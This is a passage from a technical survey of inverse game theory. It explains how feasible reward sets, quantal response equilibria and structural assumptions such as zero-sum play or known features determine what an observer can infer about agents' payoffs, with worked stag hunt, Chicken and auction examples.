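Lin, Adams and Beling hold that the observer must know the solution concept in advance, because the agents' actions don't reveal it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers are more hopeful, because their programme can show that no suitable payoffs exist, and they suggest using it to check models of behaviour. Which of them is right depends on the rewards that the observer allows. If rewards can be anything, a constant reward fits every concept, so no observed behaviour can rule any of them out. But suppose payoffs are weighted sums of known features, as in Waugh and colleagues' work and, with separate weights for each player, in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026). If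 travel time is the only feature and drivers dislike it, a driver who always takes the slower road shows that either the assumption of equilibrium or the choice of features is wrong, but the programme can't be used to determine which.

More often a wrong concept goes unnoticed. Suppose the hunters have settled on Hare-Hare, each correctly expecting the other to play Hare, although Stag-Stag would give them three times the reward. An observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium correctly infers only that a hunter does at least as well with Hare as with Stag when the partner plays Hare. An observer who assumes a coordination equilibrium falsely infers that Hare-Hare gives at least as much reward as Stag-Stag. Many reward functions satisfy the resulting inequalities, so the observer has no sign of the error.

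Assuming exact equilibrium is also risky when agents make occasional mistakes. Suppose both hunters intend to play Stag but each independently plays Hare by mistake 1% of the time. An observer who takes this for a Nash equilibrium must conclude that they are indifferent between Stag and Hare. If each hunter's reward is 3 for Stag-Stag and 0 for a mismatch, Stag yields $0.99\times3=2.97$ on average, and Hare can match it only if the reward for Hare-Hare is 297. Under a model that allows for mistakes, such as quantal response, the same record would imply a strong preference for Stag. Such models can also make the inference easier. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. It proves that efficient learning is possible when the agents are not perfectly rational, although similar problems with perfectly rational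 agents are intractable.

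## The set of rewards consistent with a Nash equilibrium

Many reward functions usually fit the observed behavior, even when the observer has picked the right solution concept. The methods described so far use a prior, a margin or an entropy rule to choose one. The alternative is to report the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed joint policy is an equilibrium. Metelli and colleagues developed this approach for single agents in 2021, and Freihaut and Ramponi extended it to Markov games.

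The main argument for reporting the set is that it postpones the choice of a reward. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that the observer can then choose one to suit the application. An observer who later learns that the game is symmetric can discard the asymmetric payoffs, whereas one who had committed to the maximum-entropy reward would have to start again. Sets are also easy to combine, because if the same agents leave two records, their true rewards lie in both feasible sets and the observer can keep the overlap. Barbara and colleagues add that this approach is standard in structural econometrics, where economists estimate models of behaviour from data.

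### From the definition to a formula

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities and the joint policy $\pi$. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\Big\{(R_1,\dots,R_n):\;V_i^{\pi}(s)\ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)\ \text{ for every } i,\ s \text{ and } \pi_i'\Big\},$$

with all rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. This is the Nash condition from every state, except that now the policy is known and the rewards are unknown. The matrix inequalities in the previous section test whether a given reward belongs to the set. A formula that generates all the members shows more clearly what the behaviour leaves open.

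For a single agent, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives such a formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting it becomes

$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-A(s,a),$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state, and $A$ is zero for actions the agent takes and at least zero for the rest. $A(s,a)$ is what the agent would lose by taking action $a$ once. In the earlier example with states X and Y, setting $V(X)=1$, $V(Y)=2$ and a loss of 0.5 for each unobserved action produces the original reward. Raising the loss for leaving Y to 41.5 produces the penalty of 40.

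Now take a Markov game with a pure equilibrium, and let $a^*(s)$ be the joint action that the agents play in state $s$. Its action value for agent $i$ equals $V_i(s)$. If agent $i$ alone switches to $a_i$, the action value can be lower by some loss $A_i(s,a_i)\ge 0$, but it can't be higher. The Nash condition puts no limit on joint actions in which another agent departs from $a^*(s)$, because it holds the other agents' policies fixed. Subtracting the discounted future value gives

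$$R_i(s,a)=\begin{cases}
V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s') & \text{if } a=a^*(s),\\[2pt]
V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')-A_i(s,a_i) & \text{if only agent } i \text{ deviates},\\[2pt]
\text{any value} & \text{if another agent deviates.}
\end{cases}$$

Conversely, every choice of $V_i$, $A_i\ge 0$ and the free values gives a feasible reward, as long as it respects the bounds. The top line makes $V_i$ the value of the observed policy, and the middle line ensures that agent $i$ gains nothing by deviating. The free values have no effect while the other agents keep to their policies.

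In the earlier example of two agents with ten actions each, agent 1 has 100 rewards per state. One is for the equilibrium action and nine are for agent 1's own deviations, so the other 90 are free. For a single agent, no reward is free in this sense, because optimal behaviour relates each one to the others. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the single-agent set still has as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so optimal behaviour doesn't reduce the number of unknowns there either.

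If the agents randomise, the same relation holds for averages:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')\Big]=V_i(s)-A_i(s,a_i),$$

with $A_i=0$ for every action that agent $i$ plays with positive probability. As with noisy choice, the behaviour constrains only one average for each of agent $i$'s actions.

A lemma in the appendix of Freihaut and Ramponi's published paper gives a different answer for pure equilibria. It fixes the reward at $V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')$ whenever another agent deviates. This can't be right, because in the stag hunt with both hunters playing Stag, it would force hunter 1's payoffs for Stag-Hare and Hare-Hare to equal the 3 for Stag-Stag, which rules out the true payoffs of 0 and 1. The mistake is in the proof, which sets $A_i$ to the difference between the state value and the action value. When another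 agent deviates, the lemma's formula multiplies $A_i$ by zero, so the difference drops out even when it isn't zero. The paper's main text and its own stag hunt example correctly treat these rewards as free.

### The stag hunt after one observation

If both hunters always play Stag, the Nash conditions from the previous section are just $R_1(SS)\ge R_1(HS)$ and $R_2(SS)\ge R_2(SH)$. The game has eight payoffs, and four of them appear in neither inequality. These are each hunter's payoff for Hare-Hare and each hunter's payoff for playing Stag while the partner plays Hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two alternative payoff tables that satisfy both inequalities. One of them makes Stag dominant:

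| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the partner plays Stag, a hunter gets 2 for Stag and 0 for Hare. If the partner plays Hare, the hunter gets 0 for Stag and −1 for Hare. Stag is better either way, so Stag-Stag is the only equilibrium, whereas in the true game Hare-Hare is also an equilibrium. As in the earlier example with a Hare-Hare payoff of −1, a hunter who maximised this reward would stay with Stag even if the partner switched to Hare.

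The other table creates equilibria that the true game doesn't have:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the partner plays Stag, a hunter gets 2 from either action. If the partner plays Hare, Stag gives −1 and Hare gives −10. Stag-Stag is still an equilibrium, but so are both mismatches, because the hunter who plays Hare gains nothing by switching and the one who plays Stag would drop from −1 to −10. Under the true payoffs, both hunters get 0 from a mismatch and the one playing Hare could get 3 by switching, so the Nash gap is 3. Freihaut and Ramponi call this an anti-coordination variant of the game.

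The mismatches are equilibria only because of exact ties. If each hunter strictly preferred Stag when the partner plays Stag, the one playing Hare in a mismatch would switch. With more actions, ties aren't needed. Suppose the hunters can also choose Rabbit, which never earns anything in the true game. A reward that gives each hunter 2 for Stag-Stag, 5 if hunter 1 plays Hare and hunter 2 plays Rabbit, and 0 otherwise makes both Stag-Stag and Hare-Rabbit strict equilibria, with a higher payoff for Hare-Rabbit. In the true game, both hunters would get nothing from Hare-Rabbit, and hunter 2 could get 1 by switching to Hare.

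### Why the ambiguity is worse than with one agent

A single agent's feasible set also contains bad rewards, such as a constant, but an observer can exclude them by requiring a margin, so that every unobserved action is strictly worse than the observed one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that the observed policy is then the only optimal policy. Optimising the inferred reward in the same environment therefore reproduces the observed behaviour. In a game, a margin doesn't guarantee this, as the example with Rabbit shows. The new equilibrium depends on payoffs that the Nash condition doesn't constrain, so a learner that optimises the inferred rewards may settle on behaviour that the demonstrators didn't show and the true rewards don't support.

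Freihaut and Ramponi show how harmful this can be in a Markov game. Two agents each choose left or right once. If both go left they get 3 and 2, if both go right they get 2 and 3, and if they mismatch they get nothing. The game then stays forever in a state that gives each agent 1 per step if they matched and 0 if they didn't. Both going left and both going right are equilibria. The observer sees both go left and infers a reward that, among other errors, gives 1 per step after a mismatch and −1 per step after both go right. Under this reward, both going left is still an equilibrium, but so are the two mismatches.

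If a learner settles on a mismatch, the agents earn nothing in the true game. Either agent could have switched and received 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the later steps alone are worth 99, so the Nash gap is over 100. Both the gap and the most an agent can earn in total grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is about as large as it could be. The inferred game has three pure equilibria, and a learner that picked one at random would choose a mismatch two times out of three.

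The paper's proposition covers every algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward, but this example doesn't prove a claim that broad. An algorithm could always give each agent a reward of 1 for its observed action and 0 for any other. If the observed equilibrium is pure, this makes it the only equilibrium, so optimising the reward reproduces it and the Nash gap is zero. But such a reward only restates the policy, so it can't be used to predict behaviour when something changes. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. The table that makes Stag dominant also meets this requirement, but it gives the wrong best action for a hunter whose partner plays Hare.

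### Requiring compatibility with every equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi propose shrinking the set with a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that reward. They write this condition with strict inequalities, but the inequalities have to be weak because an agent that randomises at equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it plays.

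In the stag hunt, adding Hare-Hare gives two more conditions, $R_1(HH)\ge R_1(SH)$ and $R_2(HH)\ge R_2(HS)$. These rule out both of the alternative tables, since Hare-Hare gives −1 instead of 0 in one and −10 instead of −1 in the other. The mixed equilibrium, where each hunter plays Stag a quarter of the time, adds an equation for hunter 1:

$$R_1(SS)-R_1(HS)=3\,\big[R_1(HH)-R_1(SH)\big].$$

Matching the partner therefore matters three times as much to hunter 1 when the partner plays Stag as when the partner plays Hare, which is also true of the original payoffs. Hunter 1's best responses are now known unless both differences are zero. They are zero for a constant reward, which is still in the set. The scale of the reward is still unknown, and so is how much hunter 1 benefits from the partner's choice itself. For example, adding 10 to both of hunter 1's payoffs when the partner plays Stag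 wouldn't change anything hunter 1 does.

The definition is hard to use. An observer who doesn't know the true rewards doesn't know which equilibria the game has, and agents who have settled on one equilibrium have no reason to demonstrate the others. Computing the equilibria is also intractable, so Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularisation instead. This rewards agents for randomising and, in their setting, leaves only one equilibrium.

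### Solving the problem one agent at a time

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) infers rewards without computing equilibria. The method first estimates every agent's policy from the recorded behavior. It then takes each agent in turn, holds the others at their estimated policies, and runs a single-agent method on the induced decision problem. This replaces one game with $N$ ordinary inference problems, however many equilibria the game has.

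The method's guarantees assume that the single-agent method imitates well. An agent that optimises the inferred reward while the others keep to their policies must earn within $\varepsilon$ of what the demonstrator earned, under every reward in the chosen class. The observed policy is then an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the inferred rewards, with a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$. In games where the agents move only once, the learned policies played together have a Nash gap under the true rewards that exceeds the demonstrators' by at most $2N\varepsilon$. The proof swaps the demonstrators' policies for the learned ones one at a time, and each swap changes an agent's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. This argument fails in most Markov games, where a swapped policy also changes which states the other agents reach.

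Errors in the estimated policies weaken the imitation guarantee. If each agent's estimated action probabilities are off by at most $c$ in any state, the bound grows by $2r_{\max}Nc/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With two agents, rewards of up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.01$, this adds 4 to the bound, while an agent's total discounted reward is at most 10.

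Fu and colleagues tested the method on Keep-Away, a game in continuous space where one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. Averaged over ten runs, the estimated Nash gap was 0.011 for the demonstrators and 41.3 for random policies. Policies trained on the inferred rewards had a gap of 0.067, compared with 0.032 for directly copying the demonstrators' actions and 0.033 for an existing multi-agent imitation method. The researchers consider the three about equal, but the first agent's return was −6.50 with the inferred rewards, compared with −3.84 for the demonstrators and about −3.9 for the other two methods. The gaps are estimates because the researchers looked for profitable deviations with gradient descent, which can miss some.

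### Whether the inferred reward captures the game

A small Nash gap doesn't mean that the inferred reward is right. Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. The observer sees driver 1 swerve and driver 2 go straight, and infers these rewards:

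| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

The inferred reward depends only on the driver's own action, because each single-agent problem treats the other driver as fixed. In the explicit formula, the method sets the free rewards equal to those for the observed opponent. The inferred rewards reproduce the demonstration exactly, with a Nash gap of zero, but they don't capture the conflict between the drivers. One driver simply likes to swerve and the other likes to go straight. If driver 2 met someone else who always goes straight, driver 2 would also go straight and crash under the inferred reward, but would swerve under the true one.

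To measure how well a reward captures the game, Fu and colleagues ask whether it gives the right value for playing well against any opponents. They call an inferred reward $\varepsilon$-player-agnostic if

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}-\max_{\pi_i}V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}\Big|<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_{-i},$$

where $\hat V_i$ is the value under the inferred reward. This is far more demanding than explaining one equilibrium, but it compares values instead of choices. Adding 5 to every payoff fails the test even though it changes nobody's behaviour. In a one-shot game, swapping the payoffs of two actions that the agent never took passes the test, although it could give the agent the wrong advice against a new opponent.

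They propose two ways to get a reward that meets this standard. One is to watch the same agent play against different opponents. The other, which they test, is to restrict the possible rewards until only one fits the behaviour. Auctions suit the second approach because the rules specify what a bidder gets for every combination of bids, so only each bidder's value for the item is unknown.

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the observer can work this value out from the bid. Let $G(b)$ be the probability that a bid of $b$ wins and $g(b)$ its derivative. A bidder who values the item at $v$ maximises $(v-b)\,G(b)$, which gives

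$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{g(b)}.$$

The observer can estimate $G$ from the other bids. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, then $G(b)=2b$ in that range, so $v=2b$ and a bidder who bids 0.3 values the item at 0.6. The inference is even simpler in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, because bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

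Fu and colleagues simulated auctions with four bidders whose average valuations ranged from 1 to 2. To make the payoffs differentiable, they let higher bids win more often instead of always. The inferred averages came close to the true ones in first-price and second-price auctions and in the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell advertising slots. The researchers then lowered the average valuations of bidder 1's three rivals by 1 and measured how much bidder 1 earned in a first-price auction:

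| How bidder 1 chooses bids | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the weaker rivals, a bidder using the valuation-only reward earned 99% as much as one using the true reward, and a bidder using the neural network's reward earned 79%. The network could represent almost any reward, but it did no better than the copied strategy, whose results varied a lot between runs. In this test, inferring a reward was clearly worthwhile only when the observer already knew the rules. Real auctions may be harder, because the observer's assumed rules exactly matched the simulation's.

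### Using a set of rewards

When the observer can't restrict the rewards this much, they can still use the feasible set to identify predictions that hold for every reward in it. Barbara and colleagues see support for robust prediction and counterfactual reasoning as one of the set's main advantages. Because the constraints are linear, a linear programme can find the smallest and largest value that, say, an agent's gain from switching actions takes over the set.

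In the stag hunt, an observer who has seen both hunters play Stag and knows that payoffs lie between −1 and 1 can predict some of hunter 1's incentives but not others. If the partner keeps playing Stag, hunter 1 would lose between 0 and 2 by switching to Hare, so the observer can safely predict that switching wouldn't help. If the partner changes to Hare, hunter 1 could lose or gain as much as 2 by following. The payoff bounds alone allow this whole range, so the observed play gives no information about this case. If the observer also knows that a mismatch gives a payoff of 0, both ranges shrink by half, but following could still help or hurt. A single inferred reward would give a definite answer here without showing that the answer came from the rule used to select that reward.

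An algorithm can describe the feasible set without listing every reward in it. Barbara and colleagues' algorithms return a rule that accepts or rejects any proposed pair of payoff matrices, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs a set of rewards for Markov games that comes close to the true feasible set given enough data. These results weaken the objection in *Reward Compatibility* (2025) that, for single agents, the feasible set is a "mere theoretical tool" because it contains infinitely many rewards and no algorithm can output them all.

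The other objections in *Reward Compatibility* are harder to answer. Learning the set efficiently requires knowing exactly which actions the agent would take in every state, which is unrealistic when there are many states. Membership in the set is also all-or-nothing, so a reward under which the observed behaviour is slightly suboptimal is excluded just like one under which it is terrible. The paper therefore proposes grading rewards by how badly they fit. In a game, the grade could be the Nash gap of the observed policy under a candidate reward. But this wouldn't help choose among rewards that all fit perfectly but assign different values to everything the agents never did.

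Someone who has to act on the result also needs more than a range that includes both gains and losses. Bergerault and colleagues stress that a reward can explain behaviour and still lead to poor strategies, so picking an arbitrary reward from the set doesn't solve the problem. In the study of mice, Zhang and colleagues cite Freihaut and Ramponi's result and settle for one representative reward per animal, without claiming it is the true one. They require only that the reward make the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each animal expects its partner to do. Two rewards could both meet this requirement for the follower and still lead to different predictions of where it would go if its partner behaved differently.

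## Quantal response equilibrium and what it reveals about rewards

So many rewards are consistent with a Nash equilibrium partly because an agent that always takes its best action never reveals how much better that action is than the others. An agent's noisy choices do reveal this, as they do in the single-agent case. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, extends the noisy-choice model to agents who respond to each other.

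### Noisy choice in a game

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantal response as a continuous rule that gives every action some probability and better actions more. A joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium if every agent applies such a rule to the average values of its actions, $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$, given how the other agents actually behave. The agents therefore make mistakes, but each correctly anticipates how often the others make them.

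If an observer knows nothing more about the rule, the frequencies reveal only how an agent ranks its actions. Measuring the differences requires a formula, and researchers usually assume the logit:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta_i\,\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\eta_i\,\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i')\big)} .$$

Quantal response equilibrium uses the single-agent rule for noisy choice, with each agent's action values averaged over the other agents' play. As precision grows, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

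One way to derive this formula is to suppose that agents misjudge their options. In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022), each player perceives the cost of every action with a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the logit formula gives the resulting choice probabilities exactly. The more the errors vary, the lower the precision.

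The other way is to suppose that agents like to randomise. Let agent $i$ choose its policy in state $s$ to maximise

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)+\tfrac{1}{\eta_i}\,\mathcal H(\pi_i),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi_i)=-\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. At the maximum of the entropy-regularised objective, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)-\tfrac{1}{\eta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi_i$ gives the logit formula again, which is why many papers use the terms "entropy-regularised game" and "quantal response equilibrium" interchangeably.

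In a one-shot game, an observer can't tell a mistaken agent from one that likes variety, and doesn't need to. In a Markov game, the difference affects the inferred reward. An entropy-regularised agent also looks forward to randomising later, so its state value includes all the future bonuses:

$$V_i(s)=\tfrac{1}{\eta_i}\log\sum_{a_i}\exp\big(\eta_i\,\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)\big).$$

An agent whose randomness comes from mistakes gets no entropy bonus. If it keeps returning to a state where it acts unpredictably, the observer has to conclude that it likes the state itself. The inferred reward for being in state $s$ is therefore higher by $\mathcal H(\pi_i)/\eta_i$ than under the entropy model, up to potential shaping. Most theory on inferring rewards uses the entropy model, as do the formulas below.

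### Only averages are visible

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities removes the denominator:

$$\tfrac{1}{\eta_i}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)}=\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)-\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i').$$

The observer can calculate the left-hand side from the behaviour if it knows the precision. (If it doesn't, it can't recover the scale of the reward either, so *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) fixes the scale by assumption.) In a one-shot game, the right-hand side is the difference between two rewards of agent $i$, each averaged over the other agents' play. However long the record is, the entries of the joint-action table appear only inside these averages.

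With several states, action values also include the future. Freihaut and Ramponi separate the two parts and obtain

$$r_i(s,a_i)=\tfrac{1}{\eta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s'),$$

where $r_i$ and $P_i$ are the reward and transitions of the induced decision problem. This is the formula that Cao and colleagues proved for a single agent, and as there, $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The observer of a game therefore has two problems. It doesn't know $V_i$, and even if it did, it would learn the average $r_i$ and not the reward $R_i$.

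For two agents, Freihaut and Ramponi describe every feasible reward by solving the average for one of its terms:

$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2)=\frac{1}{\pi_2(a_2\mid s)}\Big[r_1(s,a_1)-\sum_{b\ne a_2}\pi_2(b\mid s)\,R_1(s,a_1,b)\Big].$$

To construct a feasible reward, the observer picks any $V_1$, which determines $r_1$. For each of agent 1's actions, the observer then picks agent 1's rewards against all but one of agent 2's actions and solves the equation for the remaining reward. If agent 2 rarely plays the remaining action $a_2$, this means dividing by a small probability, so a small error in $r_1$ becomes a large error in that reward.

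In the earlier example with ten actions per agent, 90 of agent 1's 100 rewards per state are free, and $V_1(s)$ adds one more free number, so the feasible set has 91 dimensions per state. Under a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the set has all 100 dimensions, because the inequalities limit the rewards without fixing any of them. Noisy choice therefore removes only nine dimensions, although the nine numbers it supplies are the ones that matter as long as agent 2 keeps its policy. A zero-sum game supplies more equations because both agents' choices depend on the same reward table, but still only 18 for 100 rewards.

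Cao and colleagues' remedy for a single agent is to observe it in two environments with the same reward. This works because the number of equations grows faster than the number of unknowns. Each environment has its own unknown state values, $2|\mathcal S|$ in total. Subtracting one environment's formula from the other's eliminates the shared reward and leaves one equation for each state-action pair. If actions affect the transitions differently enough in the two environments, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

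In a game, the subtraction usually fails. When the discount factor or the transitions change, the other agents change their policies too, which changes the weights in the average $r_i$. The two observations then involve different averages of $R_i$, so they don't cancel. The remedy still works, for $r_i$ only, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, for example because a computer controls them. However, a second average adds information about the joint table. Bergerault and colleagues collect such averages deliberately, by letting the observer choose policies and play them against the agent.

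### Inverting the stag hunt

The stag hunt illustrates how much an observer can learn from the averages. The hunters have the original payoffs of 3 each for Stag-Stag, 1 each for Hare-Hare and nothing for a mismatch. Hunter 1 has precision 0.5 and hunter 2 has precision 1. In the quantal response equilibrium, hunter 1 plays Stag 78.4% of the time and hunter 2 plays it 89.4% of the time. The observer knows these frequencies and the precisions, but not the payoffs.

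Let $x$ be what a hunter gains by playing Hare instead of Stag when the partner plays Stag, and $y$ what it gains by doing so when the partner plays Hare. The true values are −3 and 1. If the observer knows that the payoffs are symmetric, $x$ and $y$ are the same for both hunters, and the unrounded log-ratios give

$$0.894\,x+0.106\,y=-2.58,\qquad 0.784\,x+0.216\,y=-2.14 .$$

The first equation comes from hunter 1's choices, weighted by hunter 2's frequencies, and the second from hunter 2's choices. The solution is $x\approx-3.0$ and $y\approx1.0$. The observer now knows every payoff difference that affects the hunters' choices, but not the payoffs themselves.

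This example comes from Freihaut and Ramponi, whose text mistakenly gives the first difference as 3 instead of −3. They also describe 0.5 and 1 as regularisation weights, which are temperatures in their definition, but the frequencies they use match precisions of 0.5 and 1. At a temperature of 0.5, which is a precision of 2, hunter 1 would play Stag over 99% of the time.

The two equations differ only because the hunters have different precisions. If they had the same precision, they would play Stag equally often and the observer would get the same equation twice. Even with different precisions, the equations are so similar that a small estimation error changes the solution a lot. If the observer estimated hunter 1's frequency of Stag at 80% instead of 78.4%, the solution would change to about −3.5 and 3.3, more than tripling the apparent advantage of Hare when the partner plays Hare.

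Without symmetry, each hunter has its own $x$ and $y$, and the observer has only one equation per hunter. If hunter 1's $y$ could be anything from −10 to 10, its $x$ would have to lie between −4.1 and −1.7. So the observer can be fairly sure that hunter 1 prefers Stag when its partner plays Stag, as the partner usually does, but knows almost nothing about which action hunter 1 would prefer if the partner played Hare.

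Freihaut and Ramponi point out that the two misleading payoff tables from their earlier example no longer fit. That is correct for those exact numbers, and with symmetric payoffs the observer can rule out similar tables as well. Without symmetry, a close relative of the first table survives:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 2.76, 2.45 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

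These payoffs reproduce the observed frequencies as well as the true ones do, but they make Stag better for both hunters whatever the partner does. Hunter 1's payoff at Hare-Hare is 2 lower than the true one, and its payoff for playing Hare when the partner plays Stag, measured relative to Stag-Stag, is 0.24 higher. The partner plays Stag about 8.5 times as often as Hare, so the two changes cancel on average.

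### Rewards that split into separate parts

The observer could also recover the table by assuming that it has a simpler structure. Freihaut and Ramponi consider linearly separable rewards, which are the sum of a part for each agent's action:

$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2)=f(s,a_1)+g(s,a_2).$$

In a one-shot game, $g$ contributes the same amount to all of agent 1's actions, so it drops out of the log-ratios, and these determine $f$ up to a constant. If the game is also zero-sum, agent 2's choices determine $g$ in the same way. Freihaut and Ramponi write the conditions for agent 1 as a system of linear equations whose left-hand side is

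$$f(s,a_1)-\sum_{b}\pi_1(b\mid s)\,f(s,b)$$

for each action $a_1$. Adding a constant to $f$ leaves this unchanged, and nothing else does, so the system has rank $|\mathcal A_1|-1$. They conclude that the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant.

This conclusion is too strong for games with several states, because the right-hand side of the system contains the unknown state values. Suppose only agent 1's actions affect the transitions. Potential shaping then adds a term that depends only on the state and $a_1$, so the shaped reward is still separable and zero-sum, and both agents behave as before. The ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for a single agent therefore remains.

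Separability is also a strong assumption about the agents' rewards. In a one-shot game, it means that the others' actions never affect which of its own actions an agent prefers. For a hunter, this would require $x=y$. An observer who assumed separability in the stag hunt would infer that hunter 1 values Stag 2.58 more than Hare and hunter 2 values it 2.14 more, whatever the partner does. These values fit the record perfectly but leave out the reason for coordinating, much as the inferred rewards in Chicken left out the conflict between the drivers. In a Markov game with separable rewards, the agents interact strategically only through their joint effect on the next state.

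### When there is only one equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi rely on entropy regularisation to leave only one equilibrium, but the work they cite for this, by Leonardos and colleagues in 2021, is about competitive games. Gonzales and colleagues are more careful in their introduction and call quantal response equilibria "often unique". The stag hunt shows why the qualification is necessary. If both hunters have the same precision, the equilibria are as follows:

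| Precision of both hunters | How often each hunter plays Stag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.13 or 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.22 or 1.00 |

The game has one quantal response equilibrium up to a precision of about 3.6 and three above that. As precision rises further, the three approach the Nash equilibria, in which the hunters never play Stag, play it a quarter of the time, or always play it.

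Low precision leads to a single equilibrium because it makes the hunters respond weakly to each other. If the partner's frequency of Stag rises by one percentage point, a hunter's own frequency rises by at most $\eta_i$ points. When the product of the two precisions is below 1, each round of mutual adjustment is smaller than the one before, so all starting points lead to the same equilibrium. Precisions of 0.5 and 1 meet this condition, so the example in the previous part has only one equilibrium.

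In a zero-sum game, a single equilibrium exists at any finite precision. With a common precision $\eta$, it solves

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\sum_{a_1,a_2}\pi_1(a_1)\pi_2(a_2)R(a_1,a_2)+\tfrac1\eta\mathcal H(\pi_1)-\tfrac1\eta\mathcal H(\pi_2),$$

and the entropy terms curve the objective so that neither player has two equally good responses. Yu and colleagues prove uniqueness under a more general condition, for any number of players, which requires that a certain matrix built from all the players' costs has no negative eigenvalues. For two players with ordinary payoff tables, this amounts to a zero-sum interaction plus a separate payoff for each player's own action. It therefore excludes the stag hunt even at precisions where the stag hunt has only one equilibrium.

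Having several equilibria is more of a problem for prediction than for inference. At precision 4, forecasting a new pair of hunters' behavior from the correct payoffs gives three answers. But the log-ratio equations hold at every quantal response equilibrium, so an observer inferring the payoffs doesn't need to know which one the agents have reached or how many there are. Seeing several can even help. An observer who watched some pairs settle at 0.03 and others at 0.13, also at this precision, would get two different averages for each hunter, enough to solve for $x$ and $y$ without assuming symmetry. The observer would have to keep the two groups apart, because their pooled frequencies don't form an equilibrium.

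### Zero-sum games with known features

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* combines two sources of structure. The game is zero-sum, which guarantees a single equilibrium and makes both players' choices informative about the same table. And the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $R(a_1,a_2)=\phi(a_1,a_2)\cdot\theta$, so the observer only has to find the weights $\theta$. If player 1 has $m$ actions and player 2 has $n$, comparing each action with the player's first action gives

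$$\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2)\big[\phi(a_1,a_2)-\phi(1,a_2)\big]\cdot\theta=\tfrac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\pi_1(1)},$$

$$\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\big[\phi(a_1,a_2)-\phi(a_1,1)\big]\cdot\theta=-\tfrac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\pi_2(1)} .$$

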